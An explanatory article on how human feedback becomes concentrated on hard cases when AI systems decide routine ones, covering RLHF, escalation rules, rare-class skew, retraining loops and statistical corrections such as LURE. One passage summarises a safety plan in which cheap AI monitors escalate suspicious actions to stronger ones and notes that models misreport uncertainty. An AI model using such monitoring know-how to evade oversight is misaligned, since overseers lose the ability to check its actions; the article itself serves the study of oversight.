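# Human feedback when AI handles the routine cases and people see only the hard ones

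## How human feedback comes to be concentrated on hard cases

In machine learning, human feedback consists of people's judgments about an AI system's outputs, such as which of two answers is better, whether a sentence is true, or whether a message breaks a rule. Developers use these judgments to train and evaluate models. People originally made nearly all such judgments, but AI systems now make a large share. In one widely studied arrangement, an AI decides the cases on which it is confident and sends the rest to people, so the human labels cover only a small and unusual part of the system's work.

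### Human labels in training and in evaluation

Training usually starts from preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same prompt and a label marking the better one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that this format is used because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The label only compares the two outputs, which may both be right or both be wrong. Labellers often grade how strongly they prefer one output on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the grade to a win or loss before training.

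A reward model learns from many such pairs to give any single output a score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Lecture 8* on the book's website gives it in the form that reward models use, here with the prompt left out:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the margin, which is the difference between the scores. A margin of 0 gives each output an even chance of being chosen, a margin of 2 gives the higher-scoring one an 88% chance, and a margin of 4 gives it a 98% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model by reinforcement learning, with the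 reward model's score as the reward. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, describes a reward model as a cheap approximation of an expensive oversight signal. People label thousands of pairs of responses and the reward model scores everything else, so it has to extrapolate to cases the labellers did not see.

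Evaluations use human labels as the answer key, even when an AI does the grading, because people still have to check the grader. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 LLM judges (language models that grade the outputs of other models) with human annotators on 1,994 samples. To pass, a judge needed a high correlation with the human scores and also had to agree with the annotators about as well as a typical annotator does, which 23 of the models did. In a test like this, peculiarities in the human labels can lead to a wrong verdict on the judge.

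### How AI raters took over part of the work

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLM judges have become the default way to evaluate open-ended outputs. In training, AI has only partly replaced people. Lambert reports that AI-written examples have largely replaced human-written ones for teaching models to follow instructions. For preference data, academic work finds that AI labels perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. People also still create the benchmarks and the ground-truth labels. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists reinforcement learning from both human and AI feedback, and its card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) still mentions crowd workers who select preferences and evaluate safety.

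Lambert notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows the exact balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models. It is equally hard for outsiders to tell how far the laboratories' production pipelines route cases by confidence. But the public record now contains many proposals and experiments.

Most of these proposals build on two older ideas from machine learning. One is selective prediction, in which a model gives an answer with a confidence score. If the score clears a threshold, the answer stands. Otherwise, the model abstains and someone else decides. The cases that the AI decides alone are the routine cases, and they normally receive no human label. The cases that it passes to a person are the escalated cases, and the rule that separates the two groups is the escalation rule. Coverage is the share of all cases that the AI decides alone. Raising the threshold lowers coverage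 and, if the confidence score is informative, makes the accepted answers more accurate.

A system that learns to defer compares how likely the AI and the person are to be right on each case, whereas selective prediction considers only the AI. It can therefore keep a case the AI is unsure about if people do even worse on similar cases. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested both types of rule in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. One rule sent a case to people whenever the model's confidence fell below a fitted threshold. Another used two statistical models, one to predict whether the AI would be right and one to predict whether the human raters would be. The second rule uses more information but needs more data, because predicting human accuracy requires first collecting human answers across the whole range of cases.

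*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that applied the threshold rule to an AI rater, which checked single sentences from Gemini's answers against web searches. The team ran the rater 50 times on each sentence, took the majority verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the confidence score. Paid human raters labelled all 1,918 sentences, at about 25 an hour, so that the team could compare every possible threshold. At a threshold of 0.62, 280 sentences went to people and the AI rated the other 1,638 (85% coverage). The combination was right on 89.3% of sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

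The AI made about 236 errors on the full set. The reported accuracies imply that about 111 of them were among the 280 escalated sentences and roughly 125 were among the sentences the AI would have kept. The threshold concentrated the errors very well, since the AI got 40% of the escalated sentences wrong, against 8% of the others. But more than half of the errors were still in sentences that no rater would see in ordinary operation.

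Shah and colleagues include this kind of routing in a general plan for oversight. They expect human oversight to stay too expensive to apply to every action of a powerful model, so cheaper AI judges would do most of it and seek further guidance when unsure. In deployment, a cheap monitor would look at everything and escalate the most suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable and more expensive one. The plan depends on judges whose confidence is well calibrated, meaning that it matches their accuracy, and Shah and colleagues concede that language models don't reliably report their own uncertainty.

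Several 2026 papers build such systems. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an AI judge of factual answers accepts its own verdict if it is confident, searches the web if it is not, and flags the item for human review if it is still unsure after the search. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, applied an accept-or-escalate rule to audits of patient records, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Two of the 16 systems tested were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% with human help, the first needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%. The share of cases people see therefore depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its errors, which can differ a good deal between equally accurate systems.

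Confidence sometimes barely separates hard items from easy ones. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) includes a task about empathy in which 78% of the items received a confidence of at least 0.9. Only 38.3% of those confident labels were correct, barely above the task's base rate of 37.1%. An escalation rule with a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted all of those labels and sent people the other 22% of items, which were not much harder. One remedy is to check whether several AI agents agree before relying on confidence. In *TRAE* (2026), a system for annotating text on companies' environmental and social conduct, confidence was much better calibrated on items where the agents had already reached full consensus.

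An AI judge's uncertain cases can go to another AI instead of a person. Li and colleagues pass the uncertain verdicts of a very cheap judge to GPT-6 Astra, which costs about 277 times as much per judgment. The cheap judge escalated 25% of pairs on a benchmark of fairly ordinary preferences and 65% on one that focused on difficult questions of correctness. If people came third in such a chain, they would see only the cases that both AI systems had failed to settle.

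Sending people the uncertain cases is older than AI raters. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early system, developed with DeepMind, that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons of short video clips. As training went on, the system requested comparisons of the clips whose ranking it was least sure of, in order to learn as much as possible from each label, a practice known as active learning. Present-day escalation selects similar cases, but its aim is to get each case right without paying people to look at all of them. Lambert observes that developers who still buy human data now direct much of it to challenging tasks at the frontier of what models can do, which also concentrates human feedback on hard cases.

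### Three meanings of "hard"

The word "hard" covers at least three conditions in these cases, and research on escalated cases often does not distinguish between them.

A case can be hard in the sense that the model is uncertain about it, which is the only kind of difficulty a confidence threshold can detect. Another model, or the same model after retraining, may be confident about the same case. An uncertain model can also be right, as the AI rater was 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences in the DeepMind experiment.

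A case can also be hard in the sense that people disagree about it. Split votes reveal the disagreement even without an answer key. People may disagree because a rule is vague, their tastes differ, or two outputs are nearly equal in quality. Model uncertainty tracks human disagreement only loosely. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) examined three small models that score students' work, and all three were less confident where human scorers had split than where they had been unanimous. Claude Haiku's average confidence was 0.91 on unanimous cases and 0.83 on split ones. Gemini Lite's was 0.994 and 0.980, which leaves almost no difference for a confidence threshold to detect.

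Finally, people may often be wrong about a case. To find this out one needs a reference better than the raters themselves, such as expert labels or a curated answer key, because raters can be unanimous and mistaken. Shi and colleagues had such references for 3,957 safety-related items. Panels of three raters were right on 62.5% of them and an AI on 65.3%, which looks like a tie. But the people were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. That leaves 22% on which both were wrong. If human and AI errors had nothing to do with each other, the figure would be about 13%, and if they were the same errors it would be about 35%. What defeats the model and what defeats people overlap, then, but they are far from identical. (The team chose tasks on which models did poorly, so the error rates themselves are higher than in everyday work.)

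A router that always picked the right source would have scored 78.0% on those items. Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations of routing by confidence, and the best policy in each scored on average 0.3 points lower than using the better of the two sources alone. The model's confidence was a poor guide to where people would do better. It was a useful guide in the DeepMind experiment, where people's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 71.3% on the low-confidence sentences, but the AI's fell by much more.

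### An example with 10,000 cases

In an invented example, a platform has to decide whether each of 10,000 messages breaks its rules, and every message has a correct yes-or-no answer. An AI decides 9,000 of them alone, so coverage is 90%, and it escalates the other 1,000 to people.

| | Cases | Errors if the AI decides | Errors if people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cases | 9,000 | 180 | 270 |
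| Escalated cases | 1,000 | 400 | 250 |

In operation, the AI makes 180 errors on the routine cases and people make 250 on the escalated ones. The other two error counts are hypothetical. The AI would make 400 errors if it decided the escalated cases, and people would make 270 if they decided the routine ones, since they would be right on 97% of them.

No reviewer sees the 180 errors, so nobody corrects or labels them. They are 2% of the routine cases, but they account for 180 of the 430 wrong decisions the platform makes. We know the number here because the example specifies it. The platform's managers would not know it, because all their human feedback comes from the other 1,000 messages.

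Reward models that learn from human labels have only those 1,000 messages to learn from. Reviewers see only these escalated messages, so they base their sense of what is normal, and of where to draw the line, on an unusual sample. The platform also uses the messages to measure how accurate people and AI are, and it will judge its next model against that baseline.

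## Which cases reach people, and how the mix shifts with retraining

In the invented example, people saw 1,000 of the platform's 10,000 messages. A different escalation rule could send them a different 1,000 to label. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three common rules on tasks where a model sorts cases into classes, such as hateful and harmless messages. All three sent people a disproportionate number of cases from classes that were rare in the model's training data.

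### Three escalation rules

Selective Prediction, the simplest of the three, uses a confidence threshold. The model gives each class a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. If it gives a chest X-ray a 93% chance of being clear and a 7% chance of showing a collapsed lung, its confidence is 93%.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a procedure for choosing the threshold. The developer sets a limit on the error rate, and the procedure uses a labelled sample to find a threshold that leaves as many cases as possible to the AI while keeping its error rate on them under the limit, with high probability. With a limit of 1% on a standard set of small photographs, the model handled 78.6% of about 5,000 test images and got 0.92% of those wrong, or about 36 images, none of which would have reached a person. The procedure needs correct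 labels for a random sample of all cases, which a company that labels only its escalated cases does not have.

Compare Confidence is a form of learning to defer, so it weighs the human's chance of error as well as the AI's. It goes back to *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019), which estimated the AI's and the doctors' chances of error separately for each case. Raghu and colleagues tested this on photographs of the retina that doctors check for diabetic eye disease. Doctors alone were wrong on about 5.5% of the images and the algorithm alone on 4%. Dividing the images between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, partly because several doctors could look at each image that the algorithm did not handle.

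The classifier in Compare Confidence learns its task without regard to what people are good at. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, train the classifier and the escalation rule together, with a method they call Realizable Surrogate. The model produces a score g for each class and one more score for handing the case over. The case goes to a person if the handover score is the highest. For each training case, the method minimises this loss:

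loss = −2 log [ (e^g(correct class) + h · e^g(handover)) / (sum of e^g over all classes and handover) ]

Here h is 1 if the person answered the case correctly and 0 if not. When the person was wrong, the only way to reduce the loss is to raise the correct class's score relative to the others. When the person was right, raising the handover score also works. Suppose the correct class scores 0, a wrong class scores 1 and handover scores 2. The loss is 0.56 if the person was right and 4.8 if the person was wrong. When the person was right, the model is under little pressure to learn the correct answer, since handing the case over is nearly as good.

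This freedom lets the classifier concentrate on cases where people are weak. Mozannar and colleagues point out that the classifier may then have a high error rate on the cases it hands over. They let the developer mix in an ordinary classification loss so that the classifier still learns something from those cases.

### Why rare classes fill the queue and confident errors stay out of it

A model needs strong evidence to predict a class that was rare in its training data. In the chest X-ray data that Pesenti and colleagues used, 3.21% of the training images showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, so the odds of a collapse are about 1 to 30 before any evidence from the image. The table shows how a model with well-calibrated probabilities would combine those odds with the evidence. Evidence of "30 to 1 for" means that images with that evidence are 30 times as common among patients with a collapsed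 lung as among those without.

| Evidence in the image | Probability of a collapse | Model's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 1 against | 0.1% | No collapse | 99.9% |
| 2 to 1 for | 6% | No collapse | 94% |
| 30 to 1 for | 50% | Undecided | 50% |
| 1,000 to 1 for | 97% | Collapse | 97% |

Evidence of 30 to 1 makes the model nearly certain when it favors the common class, but when it favors the rare class, the model remains uncertain and the case goes to a person. This is why people see many rare-class cases whose images are no less clear than the others.

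The second row shows how a confident error arises. Some patients with a collapsed lung show only faint signs of it on the image. The model labels such an image "no collapse" with 94% confidence, which is above the 90% threshold, so no radiologist sees it. The low starting odds therefore send some cases of the rare class to the queue and leave others among the routine cases.

Compare Confidence shows the same pattern because half of its comparison is the same model confidence. The human half cancels the effect only if people are also likely to be wrong about the rare class. Realizable Surrogate has few examples of a rare class to learn from, so if people usually label that class correctly, handing the cases over is easier than learning to classify them. Only Selective Prediction keeps every confident error away from people. The other two rules can escalate a case on which the model is confident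 if they predict that a person would do better still. But they have to learn where people do better from examples with both a human answer and a correct one, and a rare class has few of those.

Confident errors are common in current systems. In Chatrath and colleagues' audits of patient records, each of the 16 AI systems gave a confidence level with every answer. Accuracy on the half of cases where a system was most confident ranged from 74.5% to 83.7% across systems. If people had reviewed only the other half, at least 16% of the unreviewed answers would have been wrong. The Gemini models gave 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases. A confidence threshold can't separate those cases, so people would review all of them or none.

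Models do not always send very rare classes to people first. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) describes experiments in which one class of images appeared in training at between a half and a hundredth of its normal rate. After ordinary training, the model accepted images of that class last. When training included strong random noise, which protects the privacy of the people in the data, images of the rare class turned up at every level of confidence. When the class was at its rarest, the model often accepted its wrong answers before its right ones. A rule that sent people only the low-confidence cases would have kept the worst errors away from them.

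### How far the mix shifts in experiments

Pesenti and colleagues set each rule's threshold on held-out data so that the AI would keep about 90% of cases. On the chest X-rays, between 38% and 48% of cases of collapsed lung, the rare class, went to people, depending on the rule, compared with about 10% of all cases. A collapsed-lung case was therefore roughly four to five times as likely as the average case to reach a person.

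The class's share of the queue is its share of all cases multiplied by that ratio. Pesenti and colleagues report that 3.21% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, but the test images may have had a different mix. If the mix were the same, 10,000 X-rays would include 321 with a collapsed lung, and between 122 and 155 of those would be in the queue of 1,000, making up 12% to 16% of it. Most of the queue would still show no collapse, and more than half of the collapsed lungs would remain among the routine cases.

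A hospital might want this, since a missed collapse is dangerous. The skew becomes a problem when someone treats the queue as representative of the hospital's patients. The skew also grew with coverage in these experiments, so it is likely to get worse as an AI takes over more of the work.

For the other three data sets, Pesenti and colleagues made one class rare by removing training examples of it. They then retrained the model and measured how much of the queue that class occupied, again at 90% coverage. The table gives both kinds of result.

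| Rule | Chest X-rays: share of collapsed-lung cases sent to people | Hate speech: class's share of the queue | Galaxies: class's share of the queue | Photographs: class's share of the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Prediction | 48.3% | 47.4% → 91.9% | 53.2% → 91.2% | 6.8% → 27.3% |
| Compare Confidence | 46% | 50.2% → 89.8% | 45.9% → 67.4% | 6.5% → 33.0% |
| Realizable Surrogate | 38.1% | 47.2% → 92.5% | 51.3% → 89.7% | 5.6% → 29.9% |

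The hate-speech figures are shares of the queue, unlike the chest X-ray figures, so the two can't be compared directly, even though the hate-speech figures look much more dramatic. The class that Pesenti and colleagues manipulated was originally the majority class, so it had plenty of cases that could fill the queue. Suppose it made up three quarters of all messages. A rise from 47.2% to 92.5% of the queue would then mean that people saw 12% of its messages instead of 6%. The share they saw of messages in the other classes would have changed even more, falling from 21% to 3%. Reviewers would no longer have seen most of the difficult messages in those classes, which the model now knew comparatively well.

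The results for the galaxy images, which the model sorted into smooth and non-smooth, depend more on the rule. The manipulated class reached only 67.4% of the queue under Compare Confidence, against about 90% under the other two rules. The estimate of human error may have limited the shift here, although it made little difference on hate speech and none on the photographs. Pesenti and colleagues also used these images in a user study of how a skewed queue affects people's judgments.

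These experiments use existing data sets, and the hate-speech messages are annotated tweets, not messages from a working moderation queue. But a larger comparison, *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), supports the general pattern. It covers 18 methods, including Selective Prediction, and examines class balance on seven data sets in which the rarer of two classes made up at most a quarter of the cases. It divides the rare class's share of the accepted cases by its share of all cases, so 1 means no skew. At 70% coverage, 11 of the 18 methods fell below 0.5, and the lowest reached 0.375. A value of 0.5 at that coverage means the rare class's share of the queue is more than double its share of all cases.

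Two methods stayed close to 1, at 0.997 and 1.05. Both follow the approach Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022) developed in *AUC-based Selective Classification* for tasks such as credit scoring, where ranking cases correctly matters most. It aims to raise the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. These methods send people the cases in a band of scores where positives and negatives are hard to tell apart by rank. If positives are rare and nearly every score is low, the band moves down with the scores, whereas an ordinary confidence rule always escalates the cases with scores nearest 50%.

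Over-selection of rare classes is therefore avoidable, but these methods pursue a different goal from most escalation rules. Selective Prediction and a version of it that averages several networks had the lowest error rates in the benchmark, so a developer who cares mainly about accuracy on the accepted cases has a reason to tolerate a skewed queue.

### What happens when the model retrains

Pesenti and colleagues retrained their models on altered data, but they did not follow a queue through successive rounds of labelling. Their results do suggest that if a class takes up more of the queue when its training examples are scarce, it should take up less once people have labelled enough of its cases.

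Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 escalated messages on the invented platform are in a dialect that was rare in the training data. Suppose also that 60 of the AI's 180 routine errors are insults in new slang, which the model confidently classifies as harmless. People label the 300 dialect messages, and the developer retrains the model on those labels. In the second round, the model is confident about most messages in that dialect and decides them without human review. If the platform keeps coverage at 90%, the next least certain messages replace them in the queue. If it keeps the confidence threshold the same, the queue gets shorter.

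Nobody has labelled any of the insults, so they will stay out of the queue in the third round too, unless the new labels happen to make the model less sure about them. There will be more of these insults if the slang spreads. Retraining can therefore resolve the uncertainty that brought a case to people's attention and still leave the confident errors unchanged. Labels from different rounds also come from different selections, so a developer who pools three rounds has the cases that three different models were unsure about.

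Credit card companies have used a loop like this for years. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system, modelled on one in routine use, in which a classifier ranks each day's transactions by risk. Investigators can check only a few of the riskiest. They call the cardholders, label the transactions as fraudulent or genuine, and return the labels to the classifier, which is typically retrained at the end of the day. The riskiest transactions can include some that the classifier rates as almost certainly fraudulent, so they are not the same as the least certain ones. But the classifier still determines which cases get prompt human labels, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues identify this as a source of bias in the training data.

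The problem is less severe in fraud detection. Investigators usually check all recent transactions on a compromised card, so they also label some that raised no alert. Cardholders report many of the frauds that the system missed, though often weeks later. After a set period, the company counts every undisputed transaction as genuine. This gives the classifier labels for its routine cases, but a fraud that both the system and the cardholder overlooked enters the training data labeled as genuine.

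In earlier experiments on two sets of real transactions, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) compared two ways of using these labels. One pooled the investigators' labels with the delayed ones. The other trained a separate classifier on each kind and combined their outputs, which made the alerts substantially more precise. They suggest this worked better because fraudsters keep changing their methods and the investigators' labels are the most recent. When they altered the data to introduce such changes on particular days, the results fit this explanation. Keeping labels from selected cases separate can therefore help, but the benefit here may have come from how recent the labels were rather than how hard the cases were.

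Research on robots suggests something similar. Mandlekar and colleagues (2020) and Liu and colleagues (2022), who call their system Sirius, trained robots with the help of a person who watches and takes control when something is about to go wrong. These interventions make up a small part of the recorded movements, and both teams found that giving them extra weight in training helped. However, the training data also included the robots' unassisted movements, so it still covered routine work. And because the person watched everything and decided when to step in, they could catch mistakes even when the robot showed no sign of uncertainty. An escalation rule based on the model's confidence neither keeps routine cases in the training data nor lets people catch the model's confident mistakes.

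In more recent work, the escalation rule adapts to the reviewer faster, during the working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) starts from evidence that people's accuracy changes over hours. In one study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks whether the expert's most recent answers were right and keeps more cases for the AI when the expert is doing badly. In tests with simulated experts on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it was consistently more accurate than a standard system that ignores time.

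The system can check the expert only on cases it has escalated, and only if someone later verifies the answers. Between escalations, it keeps using the last result it observed. If it stops escalating after a run of mistakes, it gets no new evidence that the expert has recovered, for instance after a break. Like other rules that predict human accuracy, it also needs training data with expert answers to routine cases, which are missing if people label only the escalated ones.

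The same gap in the records can affect whole neighbourhoods. In *Scaling the Queue*, Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026) studied complaints to New York City's Department of Buildings about boilers, heating, scaffolds and other hazards, and trained AI agents to recommend which ones the city should inspect, escalate or leave for later. The city's records of actual defects depend on where it chose to send inspectors in the past. Districts that received fewer escalations have fewer recorded defects, so a model trained on those records could rate these districts as safer than they are.

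Aldridge and colleagues warn that retraining can make this worse. Each new model sends fewer inspectors to the neglected districts, so the next one has even less evidence of problems there. They describe this as shrinking coverage, where coverage means the attention a district receives, not the share of cases the AI decides alone. They base the warning on how the records are produced, and did not run the system for several rounds to measure the decline.

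Aldridge and colleagues measured the inequality at the start, under the city's current rules. The poorest fifth of neighbourhoods received fewer correct escalations per complaint than the richest fifth, even among complaints of similar severity. Residents of poorer areas also tend to report problems more slowly, so some hazards never become complaints. When the researchers rewarded an agent for treating districts equally, it came close to parity across income groups but handled about 4% to 7% fewer complaints. To keep the gap from reopening after deployment, they propose that the city regularly escalate a random sample of low-priority complaints, which would produce some evidence from places the model has learned to pass over.

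## What labels from escalated cases can and cannot tell about all cases

The proposal to escalate some low-priority complaints at random relies on a basic result of sampling theory. A sample can heavily overrepresent unusual cases and still yield a correct average for all cases, as long as every case had some chance of being sampled and the analyst knows that chance. With a fixed escalation threshold, the analyst knows each case's chance, but cases below the threshold have no chance of being sampled.

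### Two averages

Suppose there are N cases, and L(i) is the AI's loss on case i, a number that measures how bad its answer was. In the simplest version, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so an average loss is an error rate. The developer wants the average over all N cases but has labels for only M of them:

R = (1/N) × sum of L(i) over all N cases

R_labelled = (1/M) × sum of L(i) over the M labelled cases

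If the M cases are a random sample, the second average differs from the first only by chance. On the invented platform, the AI would get 400 of the 1,000 escalated messages wrong, so its average loss on the labelled cases is 40%. But over all 10,000 messages it would make only 580 errors, which is 5.8%. Labelling ten times as many escalated messages would only measure the 40% more precisely. The gap also widens as the confidence score improves, because a better score puts more of the errors in the queue.

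Training has the same problem because it minimises an average loss. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, show that training on actively selected labels minimises the wrong average. More data does not remove this bias if the labelled share of the cases stays the same. They also checked 15 highly cited papers that used active learning with neural networks on images, and found that two mentioned the bias and none corrected it.

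### Importance weighting

The standard correction is to count each labelled case in inverse proportion to its selection probability. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, give it in its simplest form. For each case that arrives, the system chooses a probability p(i) and requests a label with that probability. The estimate of the average loss is then:

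estimate = (1/N) × sum of L(i)/p(i) over the labelled cases

Case i adds L(i)/p(i) to the sum with probability p(i), and otherwise adds nothing. Its average contribution is therefore p(i) × L(i)/p(i) = L(i), the same as if every case had a label. This holds as long as every p(i) is above zero.

Suppose the platform labels every escalated message and gives each routine message a 1 in 20 chance of being labeled. It can expect to label about 450 routine messages and find about 9 of the AI's 180 routine errors. Counting each of those 9 errors 20 times gives 180, and adding the 400 errors on escalated messages gives 580. The estimated error rate is therefore 5.8%, which is correct.

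Large weights make the estimate noisy. The number of routine errors in the sample would typically vary by about 3 in either direction, which moves the estimate by 0.6 percentage points. If each routine case had a 1 in 200 chance of being labeled, the sample would contain no routine errors about 41% of the time, and the estimate would then be 4.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues' guarantee for their method weakens quickly as the smallest labeling probability falls. If every case has at least a 1 in 10 chance of getting a label, the method needs at most 200 times as many labels as ordinary training. If the minimum is 1 in 100, the limit rises to 20,000 times. These are worst-case limits, and in their experiments the method needed substantially fewer labels than ordinary training.

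### LURE: weights for labels chosen one at a time

Active learning usually starts from a fixed pool of cases. The system picks one, gets its label, and uses what it has learned to pick the next, never choosing the same case twice. The selection probabilities therefore change after every label, and Farquhar and colleagues show that simple inverse weights no longer give the right average. They derive a replacement, the Levelled Unbiased Risk Estimator, or LURE:

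R_LURE = (1/M) × sum of v(m) × L(m) for m = 1 to M

v(m) = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [ 1/((N − m + 1) × q(m)) − 1 ]

L(m) is the loss on the m-th case to get a label, and q(m) is the probability with which the system picked that case from the N − m + 1 still available. The fraction inside the square brackets is the probability of picking the case purely at random, 1/(N − m + 1), divided by q(m). If the two probabilities are equal, the bracket is zero and the case has a weight of 1. If the system was twice as likely to pick the case as a random pick would be, the fraction is 1/2 and the weight falls below 1.

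The factor (N − M)/(N − m) makes the correction smaller for earlier labels. It keeps the average weight at 1 for every position in the sequence, so labels don't count for more just because they came early. As M approaches N, all the weights approach 1, because a developer who has labelled the whole pool has nothing to correct.

For example, an AI might be wrong about one hard case and right about three easy ones in a pool of four, so the true error rate is 25%. The developer can label two cases. On the first pick, the hard case has a 1/2 chance of being chosen and each easy case has a 1/6 chance. If an easy case is picked first, the remaining cases keep their relative chances, so the hard case has a 3/5 chance of being picked second. The hard case gets a weight of 1 + 2/3 × (1/2 − 1) = 2/3 if it is picked first and 5/9 if it is picked second.

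| Cases picked | Probability | Plain average | LURE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, then easy | 50% | 50% | 33.3% |
| Easy, then hard | 30% | 50% | 27.8% |
| Two easy cases | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Average over many repetitions | | 40% | 25% |

No single estimate is exactly right, but LURE is right on average, while the plain average overstates the error rate by more than half.

Concentrating labels on hard cases can give a more precise estimate than a random sample of the same size, if the labels are weighted correctly. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the system picked each case with a probability proportional to its loss, LURE would give the exact average for the pool from any number of labels. In the small example, the hard case would always come first with a weight of 1/2, and the estimate would always be 25%. Nobody can select this way, since it requires knowing the losses beforehand,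 but a confidence score can serve as a rough guide to them.

### Why no weight can correct a hard threshold

Both methods divide by the selection probability, so they need every case to have a probability above zero. A hard threshold gives every routine case a probability of exactly zero. Farquhar and colleagues work out what LURE then estimates on average:

average LURE estimate = R − (1/N) × sum of L(i) over the cases that could never be picked

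On the platform, the missing sum is the AI's 180 errors on routine messages, or 1.8% of all messages. LURE would therefore give 4.0% instead of 5.8%, as if the AI never made a mistake on a routine message. That is much closer to the truth than 40%, but it makes the AI look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues observe that this bias may sometimes be small enough to accept, but the platform's managers have no way to check whether theirs is.

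Retraining may never close the gap, as with the platform's insults in new slang. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a minimal example. A model multiplies a case's single feature x by a number θ, accepts the case if the result is at least zero, and receives labels only for accepted cases. With any positive θ in the allowed range, it accepts only cases with x = 1, all of which are positive. The model could collect labels indefinitely without receiving one for a negative case. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (van Tulder and Loog, 2022) describes a similar problem identified in earlier research. If the first labels come from two groups in the middle of the data, a system that always requests labels for cases near its current boundary will keep selecting cases from those two groups. It can miss other groups entirely and so never find the best boundary.

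The fix is for the system to pick a case uniformly at random with a small probability ε and follow its usual rule otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues note that this turns any fixed selection rule into one that LURE can correct. On the platform, this would be a random audit in which each routine message has a small, known chance of going to a person.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses this repair and also reduces the noise. A second model labels every case in the pool, giving a rough guess at the loss on each. The method takes the difference between each guess and the average guess, subtracts it from that case's true loss, and applies the LURE weights. These differences sum to zero over the whole pool, so a poor second model makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. Treating the second model's labels as true would generally bias the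 estimate. The AI under test can't serve as the second model, because its labels would always match its answers and every guessed loss would be zero.

### When people select the cases for reasons nobody recorded

An AI's confidence threshold at least leaves a full record of how the AI chose cases, which is often missing when people decide which cases get a label. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies this with examples such as bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases them. The judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that is not in the file, so two defendants with identical files can differ in both their chance of release and their chance of returning.

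An analyst can use the records to estimate how likely each kind of case was to get a label, then weight the labeled cases to correct for selection on recorded features. Weighting cannot correct for unrecorded information that affects both the selection and the answer. For example, weights based on the file alone would treat two defendants with identical files the same, however many files the analyst had.

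Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs) and predict which patients would need a blocked heart artery reopened or bypassed. Only patients whose doctors had ordered an invasive test had labels, which medical statisticians call verification bias. Among tested patients, the models scored a patient who needed the procedure above one who did not in 74% to 77% of pairs. For untested patients, the team checked the scores against serious heart events and deaths in the next 30 days. The models scored a patient who had one of these outcomes above one who did not in 38% to 48% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

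The cause lies in why doctors order the test. A patient with a normal-looking ECG usually gets it only if something else is alarming, such as the symptoms or a blood result. Normal ECGs among tested patients therefore often belong to people who are seriously ill, and a model that sees only the ECG learns to treat them as a danger sign. Schubert and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation in which 70% of the disease left no trace on the ECG. Its settings imply the following risks of disease:

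| ECG | All patients | Tested patients | Untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most normal-looking | 35% | 75% | 14% |
| Most abnormal | 56% | 56% | 56% |

A model that learned the tested patients' risks perfectly would rank the untested patients the wrong way round. Weighting by the chance of testing given the ECG made no difference, and the model ranked untested patients correctly only 38% of the time. When the weights also used the alarming signs that had prompted the doctors to test, the figure rose to 64%. The researchers knew those signs because this was a simulation, but hospital data may not include them. The evidence from real patients is a little less direct, because the models had to predict a different outcome in each group. However, the 30-day events used as the outcome for untested patients were predictable, since models trained only on types of heart attack visible on an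 ECG predicted them fairly well, at 68% to 71%.

This kind of selection also occurs with AI systems. Nobody knows the probability that a cardholder will report a given fraud, or that a supervisor will take over from a robot at a given moment.

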